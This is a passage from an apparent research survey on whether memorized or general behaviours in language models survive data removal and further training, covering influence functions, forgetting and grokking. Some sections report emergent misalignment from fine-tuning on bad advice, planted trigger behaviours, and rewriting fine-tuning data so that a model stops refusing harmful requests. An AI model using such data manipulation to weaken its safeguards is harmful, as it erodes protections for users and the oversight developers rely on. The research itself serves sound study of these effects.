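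| A spoof about Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister (new) | 810 million | 2.570 | The name of a band, Nickelback |

The inference is wrong at both extremes, since the highest score belongs to a spoof that the model cannot have copied in full and the lowest belongs to a sentence it has memorized.

The score for Tolstoy is probably low because the model already gives the completion a high probability. At a probability of 0.99, another copy can raise the log-probability by only about 0.01. A well-known line also has many copies in the training data, so removing any one of them makes little difference, as with counterfactual memorization. The score also depends on length because it adds up the effects on every token, so a long completion has more room to change than a short one.

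The content of the influential sequences was a much better guide. For the famous passages, the top 100 sequences all contained nearly the same text. Grosse and colleagues found no clear case of copying in the assistant's ordinary answers, although they acknowledge that they could have missed subtler memorization. A tester should therefore read the top sequences as well as count them.

### Checking the rankings by retraining

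An influence ranking may look sensible but be wrong about which training data the model needed. The filtered-corpus experiments by Sindlinger and colleagues allow a direct check, because they identify grammar and facts that a model learns from the full data but not from the filtered data. For those test items, Sindlinger and colleagues ranked millions of training sentences, including ones the filter had removed. They scored each sentence by its influence on the correct test sentence minus its influence on an incorrect one, then counted how many of the top ten contained the grammatical pattern or stated both parts of the fact.

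On average, the removed sentences scored higher than the rest, but individual rankings varied a lot. With the best method for each kind of item, 86 percent of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the pattern for phrases such as "there are few cars", compared with 30 percent for reflexives such as "himself" and 35 percent for facts. For reflexives, a simple search for matching words, with no access to the model, found the pattern every time.

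Many of the other top sentences were less directly relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for instance, could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts learned from Wikipedia, about two-thirds of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names, such as Paris without France. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", partly because an adjustment gives extra weight to very short text.

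These results cast doubt on influence as a detector of memorization. The rankings retrieved sentences stating a fact, such as the name of a capital, less often than they retrieved direct evidence for three of the four grammatical patterns. A model has to store such a fact, so the sentences that state it should be easy to find. The models were small, and the results may differ in larger ones.

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the rankings on fine-tuning data. They studied abstention, the tendency to decline a question that has no reliable answer, in four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used 300 abstention questions to rank the fine-tuning examples, then selected the 2.5 percent predicted to strengthen abstention most and the 2.5 percent predicted to weaken it most. They deleted each set or doubled its weight, retrained from the same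 starting model with the data in the same order, and compared the results with those from making the same changes to random examples.

The effects were weak and inconsistent, and some were the opposite of what was predicted. Trying other weights did not help. Luo and colleagues then kept the questions in the selected examples but rewrote the answers to either decline or attempt a reply. This changed abstention strongly in the intended direction, much more than rewriting random examples did.

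They repeated the experiment with refusal of harmful requests in a 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives the model's scores on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, where a higher score means a safer model. The unmodified model scored 0.841.

| Change to 2.5 percent of the data | Examples predicted to support refusal | Examples predicted to weaken refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
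| Delete them | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double their weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite answers to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite answers to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Deleting the examples that supposedly supported refusal lowered the score no more than deleting random ones, and doubling the weight of the supposedly supporting examples lowered it slightly. Rewriting those examples to comply cut the score in half. Rewriting random examples also lowered it a lot, though less than rewriting the ones chosen by influence. On another benchmark of harmful requests, the scores after rewriting were nearly the same for the examples supporting refusal (0.334) and for random examples (0.346).

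The same refusal behavior looked stable when examples were deleted but fragile when they were rewritten to show the opposite behavior. After deletion, the model can still learn the behavior from the other refusals in the data, whereas rewriting adds evidence against it. Ilyas and colleagues found something similar in image classifiers, where mislabeling training images changed predictions more easily than removing them did. An influence score predicts the effect of small changes in an example's weight, and Luo and colleagues point out that rewriting an example is not such a change.

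In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) got more encouraging results from deletion. They studied emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehavior after training on bad examples from one narrow domain. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Another model judged about 45 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers to 44 varied questions to be misaligned.

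Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed that rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40 percent, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 percent. Each result came from 12 training runs. Choosing examples with a classifier that scored their harmfulness, without using the model, was less effective. Paulo and colleagues also trained models on separate tenths of the data, ordered by influence. Compared with a random tenth, the most influential tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher, and the least influential about 20 points lower.

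Differences between the two studies may explain the contrast. Paulo and colleagues removed eight times as large a share of the data, from a set in which every example gave bad advice, and averaged over many runs. Luo and colleagues used a mixed dataset, where they had to pick out a small set of examples from the rest.

In the study of bad advice, a random 5 percent of the examples produced about as much misalignment as the full set. This redundancy explains why removing the most influential fifth still left a rate of 40 percent. The misbehavior extended well beyond career advice, so it was generalized, and it was fairly stable under data removal, as the hypothesis predicts.

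The rankings were less stable across models. Influence scores from two training runs of the same model had a correlation of about 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad automotive advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. A tester therefore can't assume that the examples behind a behavior in one model matter as much in another.

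### Tracing a trait instead of a sentence

Some of the surface matches in influence rankings may come from the way the tester defines the output. The log-probability of a particular reply depends on its names and phrasing as well as its meaning. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace it with a measure of a general trait, such as malice. They find a direction v in the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, that corresponds to the trait. The output f becomes

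f = v · (activations on a test prompt)

and the rest of the influence formula stays the same.

In one test, a model fine-tuned on misaligned opinions answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Standard influence functions linked the answer to training text about topics such as legal terms, tax relief and food. The concept-based version linked it to text about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. Kowal and colleagues also filtered four datasets that were half benign and half misaligned, retrained the model and measured how malicious its answers were. Filtering by concept influence worked better than by standard influence.

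This complicates the contrast between tokens and themes in the shutdown results. Influential training sequences may share tokens with the query because the model has learned only shallow patterns, because the query is full of distracting details, or both. Grosse and colleagues used the same query for each model, so the query alone can't explain the change with model size. But for a single model, a list of surface matches is weak evidence that its behavior is shallow.

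Kowal and colleagues also tried a method about 20 times faster, which skips gradients and only measures how strongly each training example activates the direction v. On real conversations between people and assistants, training on the 5 percent of the data it selected preserved the full set's gain in following instructions and reduced the model's malice score from about 2.3 to 0.8 out of 100. But the method sometimes failed completely when the training data looked very different from the trait, as with math solutions containing mistakes.

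*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 ways of scoring training examples on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. Methods based on the same kind of information, such as gradients or shared words, agreed moderately in their rankings, but methods based on different kinds agreed little. Two testers could therefore disagree about which examples support a behavior because they used different scoring methods.

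### Reinforcement learning

Developers also train models by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes its own responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. These responses, called *rollouts*, are the training examples. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) introduces BehaviorTrace, a set of tools for checking whether gradient-based methods can find the rollouts from which a model learned a behavior.

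Nautiyal trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with the string "QZXBT", so that the cause of the behavior would be known. Ten ordinary training examples introduced the association, and reinforcement learning then gave a bonus to some of the early rollouts that contained the string. In a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without the rewarded rollouts lowered the rate of the behavior by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of other rollouts had no effect. Actual removal could therefore detect the effect of the rewarded rollouts.

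About 40 percent of the rollouts that the gradient-based methods ranked highest were the right ones, compared with 9 percent by chance, but ranking by gradient size alone, without reference to the behavior, did about as well. Gradient size worked because the bonus created differences in reward. The training algorithm compares several responses to the same prompt and doesn't change the model when they all earn the same reward, so steps with a bonus tended to have larger gradients. Among the early steps that did change the model, every method was close to chance.

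Nautiyal next sampled new responses from a saved copy of the model and computed a separate gradient for each. A score of 0.5 is chance, meaning that a method ranks responses with the planted string above those without it half the time. After a correction for each response's fluency, the main method beat chance in two of three training runs. In one of those two, it scored 0.624 on one batch of responses but 0.526, indistinguishable from chance, on another batch from the same model.

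In all three runs, the gradient of the planted string's own tokens pointed in a similar direction to the gradient of the behavior, although the rest of the response masked this signal. Scoring particular tokens may therefore work better than scoring whole responses, at least for a behavior as easy to locate as a nonsense string. A habit such as flattery, which is spread over a whole answer, would be a harder test.

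### What a score shows about stability

An influence score is a slope, so it estimates the effect of a small change to one example. A low score suggests that the behavior would persist without that example, but removing a group of examples could still eliminate it. Suppose the training data contains 1,000 copies of a license, and each has an influence of 0.01 on the log-probability that the model recites it. Removing one copy would make the recitation about 1 percent less likely. Adding up the scores predicts that removing all of them would lower the log-probability by 10, making the recitation about 22,000 times less likely. The true figure could be very different, because a linear estimate becomes less reliable as the change grows.

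Influence scores can also show why the choice of examples to remove matters so much. Suppose 500 training examples each raise a behavior's log-probability by 0.01 and another 500 each lower it by 0.01. Removing 100 at random would typically shift the log-probability by only about 0.1, because most of the effects cancel. Removing 100 of the examples that raise it would lower it by 1. The scores can therefore suggest which sets to remove in a stricter test, but only retraining can confirm that the behavior depends on them.

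The formula also works for examples that were never in the training data. A tester could use it to estimate which new examples would begin to weaken a refusal if a developer fine-tuned the model on them. The estimate covers only the start of fine-tuning, because the gradients and curvature change as the weights move. A refusal that weakens quickly at first may level off, and one that barely changes at first may fail later.

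## Which examples further training erases

Influence scores predict how a behavior would change at the start of fine-tuning. The fine-tuning test measures later changes by continuing the training and recording when each behavior disappears. The most direct early version used image classifiers, in which researchers can create memorized behavior by changing labels. If a classifier calls a picture of a frog a truck because the picture was labeled "truck" in its training data, the answer must be memorized, since no rule about trucks could have produced it.

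### Training on the second half

Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, divided a training set at random into two halves. They trained a classifier on the first half until it gave every example its training label, then continued training the same classifier on the second half alone. After each pass through the second half, they checked its answers on the first. An example's *second-split forgetting time* is

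the first pass after which the classifier never again gives the example its training label

An example that keeps its label to the end has no forgetting time.

In the main experiment, Maini and colleagues changed 10 percent of the labels in CIFAR-10 to random wrong ones. The classifier soon forgot most of the wrong labels but kept a large share of the right ones throughout. Forgetting time scored 0.94 at identifying the wrong labels, where 0.5 is chance. In other words, the classifier forgot a randomly chosen wrong label before a randomly chosen right one about 94 percent of the time.

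They also fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They list ten of the sentences it had forgotten by the third pass, and all ten were mislabeled. One was labeled negative even though it praised a piece that "works brilliantly".

Other examples are hard to learn because they are complex or rare. Complex examples belong to a large group with a difficult pattern. Maini and colleagues studied them by mixing CIFAR-10 photographs with handwritten digits, which are much easier to classify. Many photographs took as long to learn as mislabeled examples, but the classifier did not forget them once it had learned them. Rare examples have the right label but belong to a group with very few members. In a simulation, the classifier forgot these slowly. In a set of real pictures with subgroups of about 30 to 500 members, rarity strongly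 delayed learning but had little to do with forgetting time.

On CIFAR-10, the classifier's average confidence during the first stage detected wrong labels slightly better than forgetting time did, with a score of 0.95. But first-stage measures tend not to distinguish wrong labels from rare examples, which matters when they are used to choose what to remove from the training data. Removing the pictures the classifier learned last lowered test accuracy more than removing random ones. Removing the pictures it forgot first did less harm than random removal, and it improved test accuracy when the data contained wrong labels.

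### Why wrong labels go first

These results seem to support the hypothesis, since the classifier lost its memorized errors and kept its general patterns. The explanation that Maini and colleagues give is less favorable. They analyze a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of an example by a weight and adds up the results. Each example has a score that is positive as long as the classifier gives it its training label. After some training on the second half,

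score of a mislabeled example ≈ s − q × t + noise

score of a rare example ≈ s + noise

where s is the score at the end of the first stage, q is the strength of the features that the mislabeled example shares with its true group, and t measures how much training that group has received in the second stage.

The second half contains many correctly labeled frogs, and training on each one pushes the classifier's prediction for the mislabeled frog toward "frog". A rare example has almost nothing in common with the second half, so only random noise disturbs its prediction. At some point, the classifier will therefore label the mislabeled frog correctly but still give the rare example the label it was trained on. With unlimited training, it would lose that label too, and its prediction for the rare example would be random.

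The formulas suggest that a wrong label should last if nothing in the new data contradicts it. Maini and colleagues checked this in their simulation by moving the wrong labels into rare groups. The wrong labels then lasted about as long as the right labels of rare examples, and generally did not flip during the experiment. The model memorized both kinds of label equally in the two versions of the simulation, so the difference came from the second half of the data. A phone number on a single web page resembles a wrong label in a rare group because it is arbitrary and no other page contradicts it.

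Further training can also quickly erase correct answers that conflict with something the classifier has learned. A classifier trained to separate horses from airplanes soon began misclassifying planes on green backgrounds and horses on blue ones. It had apparently learned to use the background as a shortcut, which survived further training even though it gave the wrong answer for these pictures.

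The survival of complex examples is also weaker evidence than it seems. The second half came from the same dataset and contained thousands more photographs of the same kinds of object, so training on it reinforced the general patterns it was meant to disturb. The experiment is therefore a good guide to which exceptions a model loses when further training still supports the general rule, but less so when a developer fine-tunes a model on unrelated data, which doesn't support the rule.

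### Memorized text that other training barely touches

Memorized text in a language model might behave more like the rare examples, because most text neither confirms nor contradicts, say, a particular phone number. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues studied this in the Pythia models in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026). They sampled 64 memorized passages, meaning that the final model could continue the first 32 tokens of each with the next 32 exactly. Half were "recited" passages, with more than five copies each in the training data, and half were "recollected" passages, with at most five. Two control groups of 32 passages each had similar numbers of copies, but the final model could not reproduce them.

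Their method splits the effect of each training step into three factors. Let u be the amount that a step subtracts from the weights, and let Φ be the gradient of the loss on a passage, averaged along the path from the old weights to the new ones. Then

change in loss on the passage = −Φ·u = −(sensitivity × update size × alignment)

*Sensitivity* is the length of Φ, which measures how strongly the loss on the passage responds to changes in the weights. *Update size* is the length of u. *Alignment* is the cosine of the angle between Φ and u, which ranges from −1 to 1. An update lowers the loss on the passage if alignment is positive, raises it if alignment is negative, and leaves it unchanged if alignment is zero, even though the model changes. Since u is a sum of contributions, the formula also applies separately to the contributions from the passage itself, the other training data and *weight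 decay*, a standard part of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

Suppose the sensitivity is 50 and the update size is 0.01. If a copy of the license has an alignment of 0.3 with its own update, training on it lowers its loss by 0.15. An update from other text with an alignment of −0.02 raises that loss by 0.01, so 15 such updates cancel the reduction. If their alignment were zero, the reduction would last through any number of such updates.

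In the 1-billion-parameter model, recited passages had an alignment of 0.3 to 0.4 with their own updates, recollected passages about 0.25, and the controls about 0.18. Each time the model trained on a memorized passage, it therefore moved further toward that passage than it did toward a control. From step 256 onward, updates from other data worked against the recited passages, more strongly as training continued, and weight decay worked against them too. But for recollected passages, the average alignment with other data stayed near zero for most of training.

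Eichin and colleagues conclude that recited text needs repetition because other training constantly overwrites it, mostly in the model's lower layers. Recollected text needs little repetition because it occupies directions that other updates barely change, and a model with a billion weights has plenty of these.

Recollected text is a problem for the hypothesis. Reciting a passage that appeared at most five times in the training data looks like rote memory, yet ordinary further training seems to leave that ability in place. Recollected text would then be both memorized and stable, and the test works only if almost no examples are both.

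Recited text also survives the removal of one copy, while recollected text depends on its few copies. Further training that leaves out both may reverse which is more stable, because recited text should fade but recollected text may last.

The evidence has several weaknesses, including small samples and simulated updates. Eichin and colleagues took saved copies of each model and computed one update on a batch of text with the passages added, instead of following the actual training run. They also left out momentum, the part of an update that carries over from earlier steps, and had to estimate another part of the optimizer's state. They could not reproduce 10 to 20 percent of the passages that an earlier study had listed as memorized, probably because of small numerical differences.

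The recollected passages were all ones that the final model could still recite, so they excluded any rare text that later training had overwritten. The results can therefore show that stable rote memory exists, but not how much of a model's rote memory is stable. Some of the passages may also not be purely rote. The loss on recollected passages was already lower than on the controls by step 1,000, less than 1 percent of the way through training. Most passages with five copies or fewer had probably not appeared by then, so they must have been easier to predict for some other reason, such as near-copies that a count of exact duplicates misses.

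Text that survives further training can still be easy to erase by other means. Eichin and colleagues set to zero the internal weights that had contributed most to memorization. In the 1-billion-parameter model, zeroing as few as one weight in 50,000 stopped it from reciting the sampled passages, while the loss on the control text rose by less than 0.1. Recollected text survives ordinary updates because of the direction those updates take, so an update aimed at the right weights can still erase it.

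### Repeated text after the repetition stops

If training on other data overwrites text that a model can recite, the model should become less able to recite it once copies stop appearing in the training data. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested this with *Hubble*, a set of open models whose training data contain passages that the researchers inserted a known number of times. In one experiment, they trained four 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each and inserted the passages during a different quarter of training for each model.

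Two measures of memorization rose while the model was still receiving copies of material inserted 256 times, peaked after the last copy and then declined. One was the probability the model gave to Wikipedia passages, and the other was its preference for the exact sentence it had seen over a paraphrase. When all the copies came in the first quarter of training, the final model no longer showed memorization of the inserted data. When they came in the last quarter, it memorized more than a model that had received the copies throughout training.

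So even 256 copies did not produce a permanent memory in a model of this size. This agrees with the findings about recited text and with what the hypothesis predicts for memorized behavior. We can infer little from it about recollected text, because passages inserted only once left almost no memory whose fading could be measured. Even in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, the best of four standard methods for telling such passages from unseen ones scored only 0.55 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance.

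### Exact wording, paraphrase and inference

A test of the hypothesis also needs something more general to compare with rote memory. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, made this comparison by inserting fictional facts into the training of OLMo, an open model. They had GPT-4 write 120 passages in the style of an encyclopedia, such as one about a government of Mars led by a politician called Zorgon. The model then had to complete three kinds of sentence about each passage:

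- **Exact wording:** a sentence copied from the passage, with its last phrase missing.
- **Paraphrase:** the same sentence in other words, with the same phrase missing.
- **Inference:** a new sentence meant to require combining facts from different parts of the passage.

Forty of the passages appeared ten times without changes, at intervals of 100 training steps. Another forty appeared ten times in different wordings, and the last forty appeared once. After that phase, ordinary pretraining continued for another 1,500 steps, or about 6 billion tokens. Chang and colleagues measured how much of the improvement remained:

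retained share = (log-probability now − log-probability before the first insertion) ÷ (peak log-probability − log-probability before the first insertion)

This share fell in roughly a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of steps since the peak, so each doubling of the steps removed about the same share of the original gain. The table gives the slope of that line for the 7-billion-parameter model when training started from copies saved at three points in pretraining. A higher number means faster forgetting.

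| Insertion | Tokens seen before the test | Exact wording | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten identical copies | 170 billion | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Ten identical copies | 500 billion | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Ten identical copies | 1.5 trillion | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Ten different wordings | 170 billion | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Ten different wordings | 500 billion | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
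| Ten different wordings | 1.5 trillion | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The ability to make inferences faded 20 to 30 percent more slowly than recall of exact wording in five of the six rows, and slightly faster in the last row. This gives the hypothesis some support, but the ability to handle a paraphrase, which is also a form of generalization, faded about as fast as recall of exact wording or a little faster.

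The result for inference is also less secure than the others. The insertions initially improved inference least, so its retained share is based on smaller changes, and the straight line fits it less well. Some of the sentences hardly require inference. One ends with "interplanetary digital initiative", a phrase that also appears in a very similar sentence in the passage.

Whether the passages appeared as identical copies or in different wordings mattered about as much as the kind of question. Identical copies raised the log-probabilities more, but those gains faded faster, and by the end of the run the gains from both were about equal. The rate of forgetting for exact wording was 10 to 23 percent lower after training on different wordings, although the two groups used different passages.

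Some methods make a memory durable without making it general. *ForgetBench* (2026) tests methods that write facts into a model one after another by editing its weights. AlphaEdit, the method that best preserved answers to the original questions, lost much of its accuracy when the questions were reworded. A tester who only repeated the original questions could mistake this narrow memory for a learned regularity.

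### What sets the rate besides generality

A tester has to match behaviors on anything else that affects the forgetting rate before attributing a difference to memorization. The content and form of the new data seem to matter most. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tested whether a model trained on one of 24 facts still knew it after training on ten later facts, the same ten each time. The model was trained on each fact using either one repeated statement or varied examples.

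| How the model learned the first fact | Retention after later facts trained by repetition | Retention after later facts trained on varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

How the first fact was trained made almost no difference to retention, while how the later facts were trained changed it by a factor of five or more. If the hypothesis is right, the first fact's training should have mattered more, because varied examples might be expected to produce more general knowledge, which should last longer.

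Even when the model could no longer answer questions about a fact, it sometimes still gave the original statement a higher probability than before training. A behavior can therefore disappear while part of what produced it remains in the weights. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes a clearer case, using invented biographies so that the researchers knew exactly which facts each model had learned. Fine-tuning on new facts alone made recall of the old facts collapse. As training on the same new facts continued, recall of the old facts recovered, then declined more slowly. The model never saw the old facts again, so it must still have stored them when recall collapsed.

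Whether this happened depended on how the new facts related to the old ones. When the new facts overlapped with all the data the model had trained on earlier, recall declined slowly and steadily, with no collapse. In a pretrained language model, recall recovered only when the subjects of the new facts gave no clue to the answers. Removing a single direction from each weight update also restored recall, to a higher level than ordinary training left, with the same accuracy on the new facts. A tester who measured recall only once, during the collapse, would conclude that the model had lost facts it still stored. (Research on human memory has its own ways of separating lost access from lost memory, which a later section covers.)

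Repetition matters because a new copy can arrive before the gain from the last one has faded, and the gains then add up. Chang and colleagues suggest that if the gap between copies is too long, each gain disappears before the next copy arrives, and the model never learns the fact however long it trains. The *Hubble* models fit this account. When Wei and colleagues put the same number of copies into 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized them less on nearly every measure.

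Recency has a similar effect, since a text that appeared late in training has had less time to fade. In the memorization profiles by Lesci and colleagues, the last batches had the strongest effects at the end of training. Recency could easily distort a comparison between behaviors. If a model learned a general skill early in pretraining and a refusal in its last week of training, the two behaviors would differ in age as well as generality.

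Larger models seem to forget more slowly. In the Pythia models, the forces that overwrite recited text were weaker at larger sizes, and in the largest models weight decay slightly favored memorized text on average. *Extending Memorization Dynamics in Pythia Models from Instance-Level Insights* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that forgetting increases with size, but it counts a passage as forgotten when a smaller model reproduces it and a larger one does not. That is a difference between two models rather than a loss during training. Pretraining may also help a model retain what it learns later. According to *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (2021), pretrained BERT forgot examples at a far lower rate than a version without pretraining.

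The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, can by itself determine how much a model forgets. When Maini and colleagues used a very low rate for the second half of the data, the classifier kept nearly everything, so forgetting time could no longer separate wrong labels from right ones. They warn that a very high rate can destroy everything the classifier has learned. In the OLMo experiment, the model from late in pretraining forgot identical copies more slowly than the two earlier models, but this difference disappeared when all three trained at the same learning rate.

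The model also forgot faster when Chang and colleagues cut the number of sequences in each update from 2,048 to 128, and the effect was greatest for inference. Fine-tuning usually uses small batches, so inference's modest advantage in pretraining could shrink or disappear in a fine-tuning test.

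## Why general solutions might be sturdier

General solutions might last longer for at least two reasons, though the forgetting experiments give this hypothesis only mixed support. The first is efficiency. A rule can cover any number of examples with the same weights, while memorization takes extra weight for each example, so training that keeps the weights small should strengthen the rule. The second is the curvature of the loss. Thousands of examples may hold a rule's weights in place, while the weights that store a memorized example may be held in place only by that example.

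### Grokking

The efficiency argument comes from research on *grokking*, in which a network first memorizes its training data and much later learns the rule behind them. The standard task is modular addition, in which the network adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trains on only some of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon answers all of those correctly but fails on the rest. With more training on the same sums, its accuracy on the rest climbs to 100 percent. In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained a small network on barely enough sums to generalize. It memorized them within 500 steps but needed about 3,500 to generalize.

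Why does the network keep changing once it answers every training sum correctly? Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain this by a competition between two *circuits*, or internal mechanisms. One memorizes the training sums and the other computes the answer by a rule. The competition depends on weight decay, which amounts to adding a penalty to the loss:

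total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × (sum of the squared weights)

Here α sets the strength of the penalty. The network can lower its prediction loss by becoming more confident, but that takes larger weights, which raise the penalty. A circuit is *efficient* if it produces confident correct answers with small weights. If the general circuit is more efficient, the total loss falls as that circuit grows and the memorizing one shrinks. The memorizing circuit comes first only because the network learns it faster. In a simulation by Varma and colleagues, grokking disappeared when the general circuit was less efficient, or when the network learned both circuits equally fast.

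The general circuit for addition modulo 113 turns each number into an angle, adds the angles and reads off the result, like moving the hand of a clock with 113 hours. Adding another sum to the training data requires no change to this circuit, whereas a memorizing circuit has to store the new answer.

### The critical dataset size

Suppose that memorizing a sum adds 1 to the total of the squared weights, and that learning the rule adds 1,000 however many sums it covers. Memorizing 400 sums then adds less than learning the rule, but memorizing 4,000 adds more. The two amounts are equal at 1,000 sums, which Varma and colleagues would call the *critical dataset size*. Weight decay strengthens the rule when the dataset is larger than this and memorization when it is smaller.

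To check this, they trained some networks on random answers, which a network can only memorize, and others on so many correct sums that over 95 percent of the output came from the rule. As the dataset grew, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to reach the same confidence, while the networks that used the rule did not. Efficiency varied a lot with the random starting weights, though, and the most efficient memorizing circuits beat some of the general ones.

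Near the critical size, the two circuits should be evenly matched. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on sets of 1,500 to 2,050 sums and found at least six that settled at partial accuracy on unseen sums, which they call *semi-grokking*. One of their examples reached 83 percent. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before generalizing fully.

### Losing a rule by training on too little

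The theory also predicts that a network can lose a rule it has already learned, which Varma and colleagues call *ungrokking*. They trained networks on all 12,769 sums, then continued training on only a small subset. They tried seven subset sizes between 390 and 1,494 sums, with ten runs at each size. The subsets contained no wrong answers, and the networks kept answering everything in them correctly. But when the subset was small enough, accuracy on the remaining sums fell almost to zero. With subsets of 800 to 1,000 sums, some networks ended at about 70 percent.

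The networks had trained on those remaining sums in the first stage, but nearly all of their output at the end of that stage came from the rule. They therefore lost the rule, not a store of answers. The strength of weight decay, α, barely affected the final accuracy, as expected from the theory, because changing α scales the penalty on both circuits equally. Accuracy also fell on nine other arithmetic and algebra tasks, often to nearly zero.

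Because of ungrokking, a general behavior can fail a data-removal test. Removing half of the sums would leave about 6,400, enough for a retrained network to learn the rule again. If 95 percent were removed, a retrained network would memorize the remaining 640 or so. A tester who tried only the larger removal might conclude that the original network had memorized its answers. The result here depends on how many sums remain, whereas particular examples matter in the searches for data support by Ilyas and colleagues.

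The result of a removal test may also depend on whether the tester retrains from scratch. Varma and colleagues found that a network that had to learn the rule needed about 2,000 sums to reach 70 percent accuracy, while networks that already had the rule kept that accuracy with fewer than half as many. Between those sizes, a rule could fail a removal test that retrains from scratch but survive further training on the same reduced data. For this reason, Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size an oversimplified concept.

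### Where the efficiency argument breaks down

The argument relies on weight decay, but networks sometimes grok without it. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation and suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar effect. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, offer stronger evidence against the theory. They trained a network on 20 percent of the sums for one modulus, normally too few for it to generalize. When it also learned to match the output probabilities of a network that had mastered another modulus, it generalized even without weight decay, and its weights grew. A network can therefore move to a general solution while its weights are growing. The result does not show that 20 percent of the sums was enough, because the other network's probabilities carry information about addition that the bare answers lack.

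Without weight decay, a network may lose a rule it has learned even if the data stay the same. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained two kinds of network for up to about 10 million steps, far beyond the point where they had generalized. Accuracy on new examples collapsed while accuracy on the training data remained perfect. Weight decay reduced the collapse in the network that classified handwritten digits.

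Which solution a model learns depends on speed as well as efficiency. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured how long small transformers took to learn modular division and how long they took to memorize an equal amount of random data. The smaller models generalized at once, even when they had room to memorize the whole training set, because they learned the rule faster than they could have memorized the answers. Larger models memorized faster, and grokking began at roughly the size where memorizing took as little time as learning the rule. Efficiency may determine which solution a model eventually settles on, but what it contains when training stops also depends on what it learned first. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that delayed generalization occurs in a simple linear model and showed that training settings can lengthen or remove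 the delay.

The most serious problem for a fine-tuning test is that efficiency protects a rule only while the training data still require it. Singh and colleagues took a network that had learned addition with one modulus and trained it on another. It learned the new task quickly and lost the old one almost immediately. The old behavior was general, since it covered sums the network had not been trained on, but the new data did not require it.

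### Is there a critical size for language models?

Varma and colleagues expect a less clear pattern in language models, which contain many circuits with a wide range of efficiencies and learning speeds. The sharp switch in modular addition depends on the circuits forming just two distinct clusters.

Zhu and colleagues looked for a critical training-set size in one-layer models that classify reviews. To produce grokking, they multiplied the starting weights by ten and used mild weight decay. On film reviews, test accuracy stayed near chance for about 350,000 steps and then jumped to 87 percent. With too little data it reached only about 67 percent, and larger models needed more data. The transition was more gradual than in arithmetic tasks. On Yelp reviews, cutting the training data to a tenth lowered accuracy by only about 5 percent. The thresholds may be partly a product of the setup, because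 *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that grokking outside arithmetic tasks usually comes from greatly enlarged starting weights.

Morris and colleagues trained language models on random strings, which contain nothing to generalize, and estimated that the models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. On real text, models memorized until the data exceeded this capacity, and their predictions on unseen text began to improve only after that point. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 3.6 gigabytes, while the training text of one recent model of that size takes up about 7 terabytes. Removing half of the text at random would still leave far more than the model could memorize. For a narrow skill, however, only the much smaller part of the data that teaches it is relevant, and removing most of that part could have a much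 greater effect. Limited storage can't be the whole explanation, since Song and Ye's small models generalized even though they had spare capacity.

*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) compares ten copies of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters, saved during its pretraining. Performance on test questions kept improving after the loss on related training text had leveled off, and the delay differed for each group of texts. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, and the routes for different texts became more alike during this period. That fits a gradual move from separate storage to shared computation. But Li and colleagues count a text as memorized when its loss is low and stable, which generalization can also cause, so they may not have observed rote memorization ending.

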